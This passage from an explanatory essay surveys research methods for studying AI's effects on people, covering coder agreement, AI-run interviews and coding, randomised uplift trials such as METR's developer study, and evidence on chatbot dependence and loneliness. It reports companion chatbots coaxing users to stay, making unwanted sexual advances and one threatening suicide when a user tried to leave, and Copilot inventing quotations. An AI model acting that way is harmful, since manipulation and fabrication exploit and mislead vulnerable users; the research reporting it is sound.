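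Coders can agree often by chance, so researchers use coefficients that correct for this, such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two coders each mark 95 of 100 answers as relevant and 5 as irrelevant, and agree on 92 of them. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would still have agreed on 90.5% of the answers, so:

Kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

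Coders can agree on almost every answer but on only one of the irrelevant ones. Something similar happened in a study by Guven and colleagues, which measured agreement beyond chance with Krippendorff's alpha. The coders scored 0.65 for specificity, just below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. They scored only 0.37 for relevance, because nearly every answer got the top rating.

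Supporters of these tests treat agreement between coders as a sign of reliability. If a second person applies the same definitions to the same transcripts and gets very different results, the conclusions may depend more on the coder than on the interviewees. But coders can agree and still be wrong, since two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

Other researchers think the test misunderstands interpretation. Glessmer (2026) quotes a paper on reflexive thematic analysis, a form of thematic analysis that treats the researcher's subjectivity as a resource. The paper argues that coding can never be accurate, because meaning "is not fixed within data". It also argues that combining this approach with coding by consensus is incoherent, and cites the remark that researchers "cannot coherently be both a descriptive scientist and an interpretative artist".

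Reflexive researchers can accept that a remark has no single correct reading and still reject some readings as mistaken. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, a graduate student who had begun to tell Claude things they could not tell their partner said, "It felt like I was having an emotional affair." One coder might label this as dependence on AI, and another as guilt about the partner. Both readings seem legitimate, and forcing the coders to choose one would lose something. But coding the remark as untroubled contentment would be wrong, even if its meaning is not entirely fixed.

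The choice between the two approaches should probably depend on what the researcher claims. If a researcher reports that 14 of 24 people mentioned guilt, a second coder should be able to check that. But a percentage of agreement doesn't help much in judging an explanation of why confiding in a machine can feel like infidelity. Many studies make both kinds of claim. Volpato and colleagues describe their analysis as reflexive and relied on one main coder, but they also report how many participants each theme applies to. Readers would have more reason to trust those numbers if someone else had counted too.

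Bo and colleagues took an approach in between when they analysed their interviews with AI researchers. They used a codebook, a written list of codes and their meanings. The first author drafted it, two others refined it by coding independently, and the whole team agreed on the final themes.

### How researchers guard against their own bias

Researchers who value agreement between coders try to keep personal views from affecting the results. They write definitions in advance, code separately and hide information that could influence the coders. For example, Guven and colleagues removed the labels showing which interviews an AI had conducted, although coders could still have guessed from the style of the questions.

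Reflexive researchers think they can't remove their views from their research and should examine them instead. During the analysis, Volpato's team kept a journal in which the main coder reflected on occasionally using AI for emotional support. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, explain that when they interview students, they consider how being professors may affect what the students are willing to tell them. They share such reflections publicly so readers can take them into account.

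Each approach misses some kinds of bias. Three coders who all think AI companionship is unhealthy may agree perfectly that an interviewee is dependent. Researchers who keep a journal can't record a prejudice they haven't noticed, and admitting a prejudice doesn't correct its effects. Looking for contrary cases helps with either approach, and so does publishing the data. Volpato and colleagues published theirs after removing identifying details and giving participants ten days to ask for further deletions. Guven and colleagues could publish their coders' scores but had promised not to share the transcripts, so outsiders can check the calculations but not how the coders interpreted the answers.

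### Interviews conducted by AI

Interview studies are small mainly because human interviewers are expensive. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) describe a platform they built on which a language model can interview thousands of people and adapt its questions to their answers. They hope it will bridge qualitative and quantitative research. Doctoral students in sociology who read the transcripts rated the interviews about as highly as those of an average human expert working under the same conditions, according to an article reposted by Digital Scholarship as *AI Can Carry out Qualitative Research at Unprecedented Scale*.

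Large samples help to find rare experiences. In Anthropic's survey, about 14% of respondents most wanted AI to help them grow or feel better, and 5% of these wanted a romantic connection with it. That is less than 1% of all respondents, but about 550 people. Interviews with ten respondents chosen at random would have had about a 7% chance of including one of them.

Guven and colleagues tested whether AI interviews are as good as human ones. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI or one of two human interviewers, who had training or experience in qualitative interviewing but were not experts. The students discussed times when they had needed help with their studies. The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers, which kept the answers private.

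| Average per interview | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Total length of answers (characters) | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Length of each answer (characters) | 112 | 150 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The AI collected more text mainly because it took three seconds to produce a question, while the humans took 39. Individual answers did not differ significantly in length or specificity, but Guven and colleagues point out that human interviewers could still be better by as much as 0.7 points on specificity. Five of the 20 people with an AI interviewer skipped questions, and nobody with a human interviewer did. The AI may have asked too many repetitive questions, or people may feel freer to refuse a machine, which would be an advantage when the subject is painful.

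The comparison favoured the AI in some ways. Human interviewers could not use tone of voice or facial expressions in a text chat, and the interview guide left out the usual friendly introduction. Guven and colleagues also discarded all four AI interviews from the first day because the system repeated questions and once produced long passages of unrelated text. They don't claim that AI can replace expert interviewers, and they acknowledge that long answers are not necessarily deep. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), which analyses 66 submissions, reports that people generally liked a short AI interview but cautions that this does not show the evidence was rich or accurate.

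In an article responding to Anthropic's survey, Cotter and colleagues argue that an AI interviewer can produce qualitative data but cannot carry out qualitative inquiry, because it has no life experience to share with interviewees and cannot reflect on how it affects them. They also object that it follows fixed instructions. Many human interviewers do too, including those in Guven's experiment, who used the same guide as the AI. But researchers who conduct their own interviews can change the study as they learn from it. If the third interviewee mentions hiding a chatbot from a partner, they can ask the fourth about it. Anthropic asked everyone the same main questions within one week. A company could adapt its questions by interviewing people in several rounds and having researchers read each round before the next.

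Interviews are also harder to interpret when the AI being studied conducts them. A South Korean user who had lost a friend after confiding in Claude instead told Claude, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." People may be more polite about a chatbot when they are talking to it, or they may tell it things they would not tell a person. Anthropic could test for these effects by randomly assigning some users to a human interviewer.

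### Coding by AI

Nobody can read 80,508 interviews closely, so Anthropic used Claude to sort them. With so many people, chance error is tiny. For the 12% who raised emotional dependence as a harm, the 95% interval is only about 0.2 percentage points either way. Mistakes in sorting could be much larger. Suppose that the software recognises 90% of the interviews that mention dependence, but wrongly finds it in 5% of the others. If 8% of people really mentioned it, the software would report:

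0.08 × 90% + 0.92 × 5% = 11.8%

These error rates are invented, but they show why more interviews wouldn't help. Someone has to compare a sample of the software's decisions with those of careful human readers. This is a good use for the agreement tests that reflexive researchers reject.

A theme's label can add meaning that isn't in the quoted text. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* used language models to code Reddit posts under themes, including "Addiction, Dependency, and Relational Displacement". Its examples for this theme include a user who had created an AI character and "had some deep conversations". The rest of the post may have justified the label, but deep conversations alone are not a sign of addiction.

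That paper describes its framework as reflexive and attributes it to Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. Both had already signed a letter rejecting this practice, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025). In it, 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries argue that reflexive analysis requires a researcher who is subjective, has a position in the world and can reflect on it. They also object to generative AI on grounds of social and environmental justice. The letter calls AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, which opposes the letter.

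Some critics of AI analysis have also tested it. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) describes a paper by Jowsey and other researchers, who asked Microsoft's Copilot to analyse five existing sets of interviews and focus groups. For one set, with 33 parents and practitioners, Copilot produced eight quotations, of which seven were invented and one was altered. It also found no themes for the practitioners, who were the majority.

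De Paoli objects that the researchers gave Copilot all the transcripts in a single prompt, asked for every step of the analysis at once and hardly tried to improve the result. The test also dates from September 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models. Invented quotations are easy to catch, because a simple program can check whether each quotation appears in the transcripts.

Improving the models would not address the letter's main argument, which is about who does the interpreting. De Paoli suggests asking instead whether an AI's analysis is close enough to a human analyst's. This test works for researchers who expect two human analysts to reach similar results, but reflexive researchers do not expect this, so they have no single human analysis for the AI to match.

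Several qualitative researchers accept part of the letter's argument but not its total refusal of AI. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, favour critical use and worry that rejecting AI altogether would isolate qualitative research. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concern about meaning but distinguishes AI-led analysis from analysis in which people stay in charge. For example, a researcher might develop a theme by reading 30 interviews, use a model to search another 5,000 for passages that contradict it, and then read those passages. The researcher would still decide what the passages meant, but would not see any contrary cases the model missed.

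Whether such work is still qualitative research depends on how the researchers reach their conclusions, not on who asked the questions. Anthropic's percentages are quantitative findings, but its observation that East Asian users often connected their desire for financial independence to family duty is qualitative. It came from reviewing what those users said. One Korean user, for example, wanted money to support their parents in retirement. The 80,000 other interviews do little to make this finding more or less convincing. Readers would learn more from the rest of that user's conversation, and from East Asian users who wanted the money for themselves.

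## What randomised trials can establish about AI's effects on people

Ranganathan and Ye's fieldwork could not show whether AI itself made employees work faster and for longer. Researchers can separate the effect of AI from the effects of other factors by randomly choosing who may use it. Most uplift studies, which test what people can do with AI, use this method.

### Why random assignment works

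Every person in a trial has two possible results, one with AI and one without, but researchers can observe only one. The table gives both for four invented programmers doing the same job.

| Programmer | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Second expert | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| First novice | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Second novice | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | −1 |

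Suppose AI saves programmers an average of one hour. If they choose whether to use it, perhaps only the novices will. If the novices average seven hours with AI and the experts average four without it, AI will seem to add three hours.

Suppose a researcher instead picks two of the four at random to use AI. There are six possible pairs. Four of them contain one expert and one novice, and AI then seems to save one hour. If the researcher happens to pick both experts, AI seems to save five hours, and if both novices, it seems to add three. The average of the six results is the true effect:

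(4 × (−1) − 5 + 3) / 6 = −1 hour

Random assignment gives the right answer on average, but one small trial can be badly wrong. In a trial with hundreds of programmers, the two groups would almost certainly have similar shares of experts and be similar in patience, motivation and anything else the researcher did not think to measure. If researchers instead compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, they can adjust only for the differences they know about.

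Even a correct average can be misleading for a particular group. AI slowed both experts, so a company that employs only experts would be wrong to expect a one-hour saving.

The reasoning depends on three assumptions. The AI has to stay the same, or "hours with AI" could mean several things. The comparison has to be clear, because "without AI" could mean with a search engine, with an older coding tool or with only a manual. Finally, one person's access to AI must not affect another person's result. If an expert with AI passes its suggestions to a novice who doesn't have it, the novice's time no longer shows how long the job takes without AI.

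### What trial researchers find difficult

Paskov, Wei and colleagues found in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that AI makes all three assumptions harder to satisfy. They interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and discussed 16 studies with them. Fifteen of the studies were randomised trials comparing people with and without AI. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six were about biology, and seven tried to assess how much AI could help someone cause serious harm.

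Paskov and colleagues sorted the difficulties that interviewees described into nine kinds, according to whether they mainly threaten construct, internal or external validity.

| Validity threatened | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Construct | The task covers only some of the ways to reach a goal |
| Construct | It is unclear what the control group should be allowed to use |
| Construct and internal | The AI changes during the study |
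| Internal | The control group gets AI, or help from people who have it |
| Internal and external | Participants differ in how well they use AI |
| Internal and external | Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations affect the result |
| External | The people of most interest are hard to recruit |
| External | Reports leave out important details |
| External | Results may not hold for later models and users |

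Several of these difficulties are familiar from other fields. One interviewee studied law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit real criminals. They can also test only a few of the methods an attacker might use. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift for one method does not rule it out for the others.

Participants' expectations are harder to control for than in a drug trial, because researchers can't give the control group a convincing fake chatbot. This is a problem for a researcher trying to measure what the model itself contributes, but not for a manager deciding whether to buy AI for the staff, because the manager would want to include any boost from the staff's enthusiasm.

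According to Paskov and colleagues, the only difficulty specific to systems based on language models is that the AI can change during a study. AI companies often update models without announcing it, whereas a drug company does not alter the pills halfway through a trial without telling the doctors. One interviewee was designing a cybersecurity experiment when the chosen model began to refuse more requests, and the older version was no longer available.

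Suppose a model raises participants' success rate by 20 percentage points before an update and by 4 points after it. If half the participants take part before the update and half after, the trial will find an average effect of 12 points. The comparison is still fair if the update reached everyone at once, but neither version has a 12-point effect. If only some participants got the update, people in the same group received different treatments, which Paskov and colleagues consider a threat to internal validity as well. Longer studies usually resemble real use more closely, but they are also more likely to span an update.

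Researchers have to decide what the control group may use instead of AI. Some allow only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so every estimate of uplift is relative to some earlier technology. A control group without any AI also becomes less realistic as AI becomes part of ordinary tools.

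The researchers then have to stop the control group from using AI anyway. An interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where the control group probably can't get hold of the drug. If AI helps everyone who uses it equally, cheating shrinks the measured effect as follows:

Measured effect = true effect × (share of AI group using AI − share of control group using AI)

If using AI raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, and 90% of the AI group and 30% of the control group use it, the measured effect is only 12 points. Researchers may pay participants for success so that they try as hard as they would in real life, but this also gives the control group a reason to cheat by using AI.

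### How well the proposed solutions work

The interviewees suggested that AI companies keep a fixed version of a model available for the length of a study. This would solve the problem of updates, but researchers can't arrange it without the companies' help. The results could also still be out of date when the study is published, since most people may have moved on to a better model by then.

Researchers can make cheating harder by blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops or scheduling the two groups at different times. They can also offer an amnesty afterwards, so that participants can admit to using AI without losing their payment. Some interviewees would then exclude the people who cheated. That could introduce a new bias, because the people who turn to AI may be the ones who were struggling, and removing them would make the control group look more able than it was. It is usually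 safer to keep everyone in their assigned group and report how many broke the rules.

Differences in skill with AI are easier to handle. Researchers can measure this skill before the trial, divide skilled and unskilled users evenly between the groups, and train beginners. But researchers would still have to guess how people will perform after several more years of practice, which is often what a government wants to know.

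One interviewee thought researchers should make more use of gradual product launches, in which some people get a tool earlier than others. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. In this kind of design, researchers compare changes at companies that have just adopted a tool with changes over the same period at companies that haven't yet. They have to assume that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is less reliable than random assignment, because a company may adopt AI just when it is about to expand.

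Researchers can also observe whole companies. Chen and Stratton found that AI coding tools increased coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into finished software. When programmers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for revision. Researchers who only timed individual programmers could have missed this extra work.

Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs, because making a trial more realistic often makes it harder to control. Their own evidence about trials is qualitative and comes from interviews. Two people coded each transcript, and the team chose not to calculate how often the coders agreed, because it wanted to interpret the interviewees' accounts rather than make objective claims. Interviews suit this subject, since published reports often omit what went wrong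 and three of the 16 studies will probably never be published. But only one interviewee worked for an AI company, and interviews with 16 volunteers can't show how often models change during trials or how many control groups cheat.

### METR's trial of software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that is unusual because its participants did their own work. The researchers, from the non-profit METR, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years.

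The developers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI, allowing it on 136 tasks and disallowing it on 110. Because the developers defined the tasks first, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting a job into smaller pieces or counting extra lines of code.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' predictions, the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder.

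Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their predictions correlated reasonably well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They could also report the hours they had spent, and the study used those reports as its measured times. But they couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. If an interviewer had asked them whether AI had saved them time, their answers would have been sincere but mistaken.

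The trial alone could not explain the slowdown, so Becker and colleagues also used screen recordings, interviews, surveys and the developers' notes. They labelled 143 hours of recordings in steps of about ten seconds, and based their analysis of activities on the 74 most reliable ones. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They were also idle somewhat more.

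The researchers considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large and complicated code. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Developers also reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. The evidence was unclear for ten explanations and counted against the other six.

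These explanations are less certain than the slowdown itself. Becker and colleagues randomised access to AI but not the developers' familiarity with the code, so developers who knew their code best may have differed in other ways too. The researchers call this part of the analysis speculative and admit that they often asked the developers pointed questions, which could have influenced the answers. Even so, the explanations help readers judge where else the result might apply. For example, it may not apply to a newcomer to a small project, who lacks the five years of experience and the million lines of code.

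A trial at Google had produced the opposite result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex task and estimated that AI reduced their time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Both results could be correct, because the two trials used different AI tools and the Google engineers worked on a task set by the researchers. Random assignment makes each comparison fair but does not make either group representative of programmers in general.

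### How the second trial became unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider the second trial's results unreliable. The table compares METR's (2026) estimates for the two trials.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
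|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither result from the second trial rules out a slowdown. The larger problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people more reluctant.

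Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI reduces the total time from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. But if the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, researchers will find no effect, however carefully they assign the other nine. Because developers can withhold tasks in this way, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, though self-reports from enthusiastic developers could easily overstate it.

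The tenth task perhaps shouldn't count in full, however. A developer without AI might never have spent 20 hours on it, in which case AI did not save 18 hours. METR (2026) expects estimates based on the tasks people did before AI to be a lower bound on the true gain, other things being equal. Estimates based on the tasks people choose now overstate the gain, because some of those tasks are worth doing only when AI makes them quick.

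The problem also affects self-reports. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

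METR has looked for substitutes for the original design. METR's Amy Deng (2026) analysed 5,305 records of seven colleagues' work with an AI coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, which gave time savings of between 1.5 and 13 times. Deng treats these figures as a loose upper limit and believes the real gain in productivity was substantially lower. The method still relies on a guess, now made by a model instead of a person, because nobody observed the same tasks being done without AI.

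Researchers can also give everyone the same task, so that participants can't withhold tasks that suit AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which should make recruitment easier, but it also means the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

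### The case for description over statistical power

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with ten participants at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They argue that formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They disagree about the aim of such studies with the many researchers who treat randomised trials as the best evidence of cause and effect and would respond to these difficulties by running larger and better trials.

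They would rather have a detailed record of how AI changes what people do. Researchers would divide a task into parts that participants can attempt even if they failed an earlier one, and record the number and kind of mistakes in each. They would also document how people used the AI, and treat these observations as a "co-equal outcome" with the numbers. In the pilot, for example, the AI distracted some volunteers by interrupting them with questions. Unlike a single success rate, such details can help developers decide where to add safeguards or improve a product.

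This kind of description differs from the interpretive research by Volpato and by Eom and Renner. Romero-Severson and colleagues want several observers to work independently, recording what participants do without guessing what they think or feel. That makes their qualitative evidence closer to what a positivist would accept.

They are right about very small trials. Suppose five people have AI and five don't. If all five with AI succeed and one of the others does, an exact test gives p = .048, and a single different result could make the finding non-significant. Careful notes on the ten people will usually be more useful than that p-value.

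The argument is weaker when applied to all uplift studies. Differences between people are a reason to use random assignment and large samples, which let researchers separate those differences from the effect of AI. Description alone has the same weakness as the developers' impressions in METR's first trial. An observer may watch someone follow the AI's advice at every step and succeed, but that person might have succeeded without it. Researchers need a comparison group and enough participants to tell whether AI made the difference.

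Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But a company eventually has to release a model or hold it back, and Paskov and colleagues report that uplift studies increasingly inform release decisions. An estimate with a confidence interval would help a company decide more than either a p-value or a description without numbers.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also think size matters. They suggest a treatment group about as large as one divided by the probability that a person would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group would have 100 participants, which they justify as enough to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But 100 people would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and a 95% chance would take about 300. Romero-Severson and colleagues favour a few large studies,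 perhaps run by several organisations together, from which researchers could develop cheaper tests for later models.

### Where practice is settling

Researchers are beginning to write common rules for these trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines, many of them adapted from medicine, psychology and economics. The guidelines overlap heavily with what Paskov's interviewees wanted. Under them, researchers should register their plans in advance, fix the version of the model, monitor whether the control group uses AI, and measure participants' skill with AI before assigning them to groups.

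For a new claim about AI's effects, the guidelines set the threshold for statistical significance at p < .005 instead of the usual .05, because early mistakes could mislead a young field. They also advise researchers who have no better estimate to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size at the stricter threshold, a trial with two equal groups would need roughly 330 to 590 people in total. The median study in Paskov's sample had 110. Testing whether the effect differs between experts and novices, for example, takes about four times as many people as testing the overall effect.

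No ten-person trial with two equal groups could meet this standard. Even if everyone with AI succeeded and everyone without it failed, the exact test would give p = .008. METR's first trial would probably fall short of it too. If its interval of 2% to 39% is the usual 95% interval, the p-value is about .03, which would be suggestive evidence at most under the guidelines.

The guidelines' template for stating a result requires the population, the task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. In that form, METR's result is roughly that, among 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well between February and June 2025, permission to use AI increased the time per task by an estimated 19% compared with a ban on generative AI. This wording is much harder to misread than "AI slows programmers down".

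The guidelines also favour sharing data and having outsiders repeat the analysis. They cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. The guidelines also include collecting data on how AI affects people's behaviour. Romero-Severson and colleagues want conventional trials to include observations of this kind.

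Following all of the guidelines may be too demanding for many teams, especially when a new model can be released before they have recruited enough participants. The guidelines are explicitly a starting point, and nobody has yet tested whether following them makes trials more reliable.

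## How the two kinds of evidence are combined, and what happens when they conflict

Researchers can combine numbers and personal accounts by checking one result against another, using one study to explain another, or using one study to design the next. Research on emotional reliance on chatbots includes examples of all three.

### Checking one result against another

In their four-week experiment with ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues measured dependence with five statements, such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". People whose daily use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.1 points higher on the five-point scale at the end. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained in the final sample, so the results may not hold for people who tired of the chatbot and left.

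Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats, mostly in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation. This let Chen and Hiniker read what the companions had written as well as hear what users remembered. They found that companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes made unwanted sexual advances, and that one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

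Both studies suggest that a chatbot's behaviour can affect how people relate to it, but their findings seem to conflict about which behaviour matters. Chen and Hiniker describe companions' violations of users' boundaries as part of what keeps people in these relationships. Fang and colleagues used a language model to look for chatbot messages that ignored the user's boundaries, and found them in about 14% of messages from the emotionally engaging voice and 3% of text messages. Yet with time of use held constant, users of the engaging voice ended 0.11 points lower on dependence than those who typed, the opposite of what we would expect if ignoring boundaries makes people dependent.

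The two findings probably don't contradict each other, because they concern different behavior. Fang and colleagues counted messages in which the chatbot failed to notice that a user was uncomfortable or needed space, and they suspect that the voice versions sometimes simply interrupted people. Chen and Hiniker were referring to coercion and sexual pressure. The products also differed, since the ChatGPT that Fang and colleagues studied was not role-playing a jealous lover.

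Researchers may discover too late that their quantitative and qualitative results are about different things. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study of AI researchers. Their interviews were open-ended, so the themes did not always match what the survey had measured.

### Using one study to explain another

Fang and colleagues also randomly assigned the topics of conversation. People assigned personal topics ended with slightly lower dependence scores than people who chose their own topics. Long daily use was more strongly associated with dependence when the topics were impersonal, such as budgeting or planning a trip. The researchers wondered whether these users had come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and were losing confidence in their own.

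Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) provide some support for that idea in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*. They asked 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 to describe AI dependence in their own words. Seventy-four considered themselves dependent, but only five of them used chatbots for companionship. Most described handing over schoolwork, decisions and ordinary questions, and some had begun to doubt their abilities. One wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot".

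The same study raises doubts about Fang and colleagues' measure. Milton and colleagues' questionnaire included four of that measure's five statements, almost word for word. The median answers of the self-described dependents were 2.5, 2, 1 and 1 out of 5. Someone who gave those answers would average about 1.6, barely above the 1.45 that Fang and colleagues' participants averaged after a week. A person who feels dependent every day can therefore score low. Milton and colleagues conclude that researchers should rethink the measures, but the respondents may also be using "dependent" to mean something milder than the clinical term. A psychiatrist might reasonably keep the old scale, while a teacher worried about students who can't start an essay alone would need a new one.

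Explanations like this are easy to find once the result is known. If personal conversations had increased dependence, researchers could have cited *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which found that people chatting with AI companions tended to express dependence after confiding their problems and receiving support. Researchers can therefore use the same body of interviews and chats to support explanations of opposite results. An explanation deserves more confidence if the researchers wrote down beforehand what they expected users to say, or if it predicts something that nobody has yet measured.

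### Using one study to design another

Researchers can use an experiment to test what interviewees describe. A trial based on Chen and Hiniker's interviews could give some people a companion that accepts a goodbye and others one that begs them to stay. If the second group returned more often and found it harder to stop, begging would be a cause of reliance and not just something that attached users remember. Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, described earlier, was similar but varied a broad style of behaviour instead of one tactic.

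Qualitative answers can also help researchers choose better measures. In Milton and colleagues' study, people who felt dependent used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but session length did not clearly differ between the groups. Fang and colleagues' main analysis used total minutes per day, so someone who asks 20 two-minute questions would look identical to someone who talks for 40 minutes before bed. In a new trial, researchers could count sessions as well as minutes and ask about lost confidence and delegated decisions, which Milton and colleagues recommend adding to future measures.

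Researchers can also start with quantitative results and use them to choose whom to interview. Fang and colleagues could have interviewed participants who used the chatbot heavily without becoming dependent, and others who scored high on dependence after very little use. Those interviews would reveal more about what protects or endangers users than interviews with ten people picked at random.

Observation sometimes exposes a flaw before the main study begins. While preparing their laboratory pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues noticed that a version of ChatGPT with audio and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. They switched to a different, text-based model. In the pilot, three of the five people with AI and one of the five without it finished the task on their first attempt. If the researchers had kept the original version and recorded only successes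 and failures, they might have blamed the volunteers for the chatbot's mistake.

### When the results conflict

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the assistants' websites in participants' browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and the difference was still there two weeks after the study. General well-being and emotional state did not change significantly.

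This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' study, in which participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks of using a chatbot, and with Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial of a companion chatbot.

| | Who took part | What the researchers compared | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, most of whom had never used a companion chatbot | Text and voice, and different topics | Fell slightly overall, with no group that went without a chatbot |
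| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people | A companion chatbot and word games | No overall effect |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 regular ChatGPT users | Two weeks and one day without AI | Fell more in the two-week group |

All three results could be true. The fall in Fang and colleagues' experiment may have nothing to do with chatbots, and the effect of starting to use a chatbot need not be the opposite of the effect of giving one up. A person who has asked ChatGPT for recipes and advice for two years may have stopped asking friends and family, a change that a three-week trial with new users could hardly detect. Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect among people who had held their accounts for longer, which is consistent with this explanation.

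Participants' written answers help explain the result. In 18.8% of responses from the 14-day group, people described seeking more contact with others, and in 7.7% they said they had asked people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. But 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives, so giving up AI seems to have changed the social lives of only some participants.

Fang and colleagues found that heavier users ended up lonelier, but could not tell whether use causes loneliness or lonely people talk to chatbots more. The second explanation has some support in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, where one user was sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". If time with AI caused loneliness, heavy users in the trial should have benefited most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this, but participants estimated their own daily use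 and the trial may have been too small to detect such a difference.

Zhao and colleagues' result has weaknesses too. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have felt that they ought to report a better social life after two weeks without AI. The final survey was completed by 86% of the 14-day group, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The 14-day group could also earn a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group.

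The two kinds of evidence can also conflict within one project. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* compares the Reddit posts of 1,984 Replika users with those of similar people. After users first posted in a Replika forum, their use of language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased more than it did in any of three comparison groups. Yet many of the 18 interviewees described comfort, companionship and a safe place to talk. To reconcile the findings, the researchers suggest that companions can relieve loneliness at some stages of a relationship and deepen it at others.

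A more mundane explanation is also possible. The analysis used people's entire posting histories, so it may have counted posts in the Replika forums, where people discuss loneliness openly. Users may have become more willing to write about loneliness without becoming lonelier. They may also have first posted in a forum months after they first talked to a companion. An interviewer could have asked about both possibilities, which would have been more useful than asking generally whether the companion helped.

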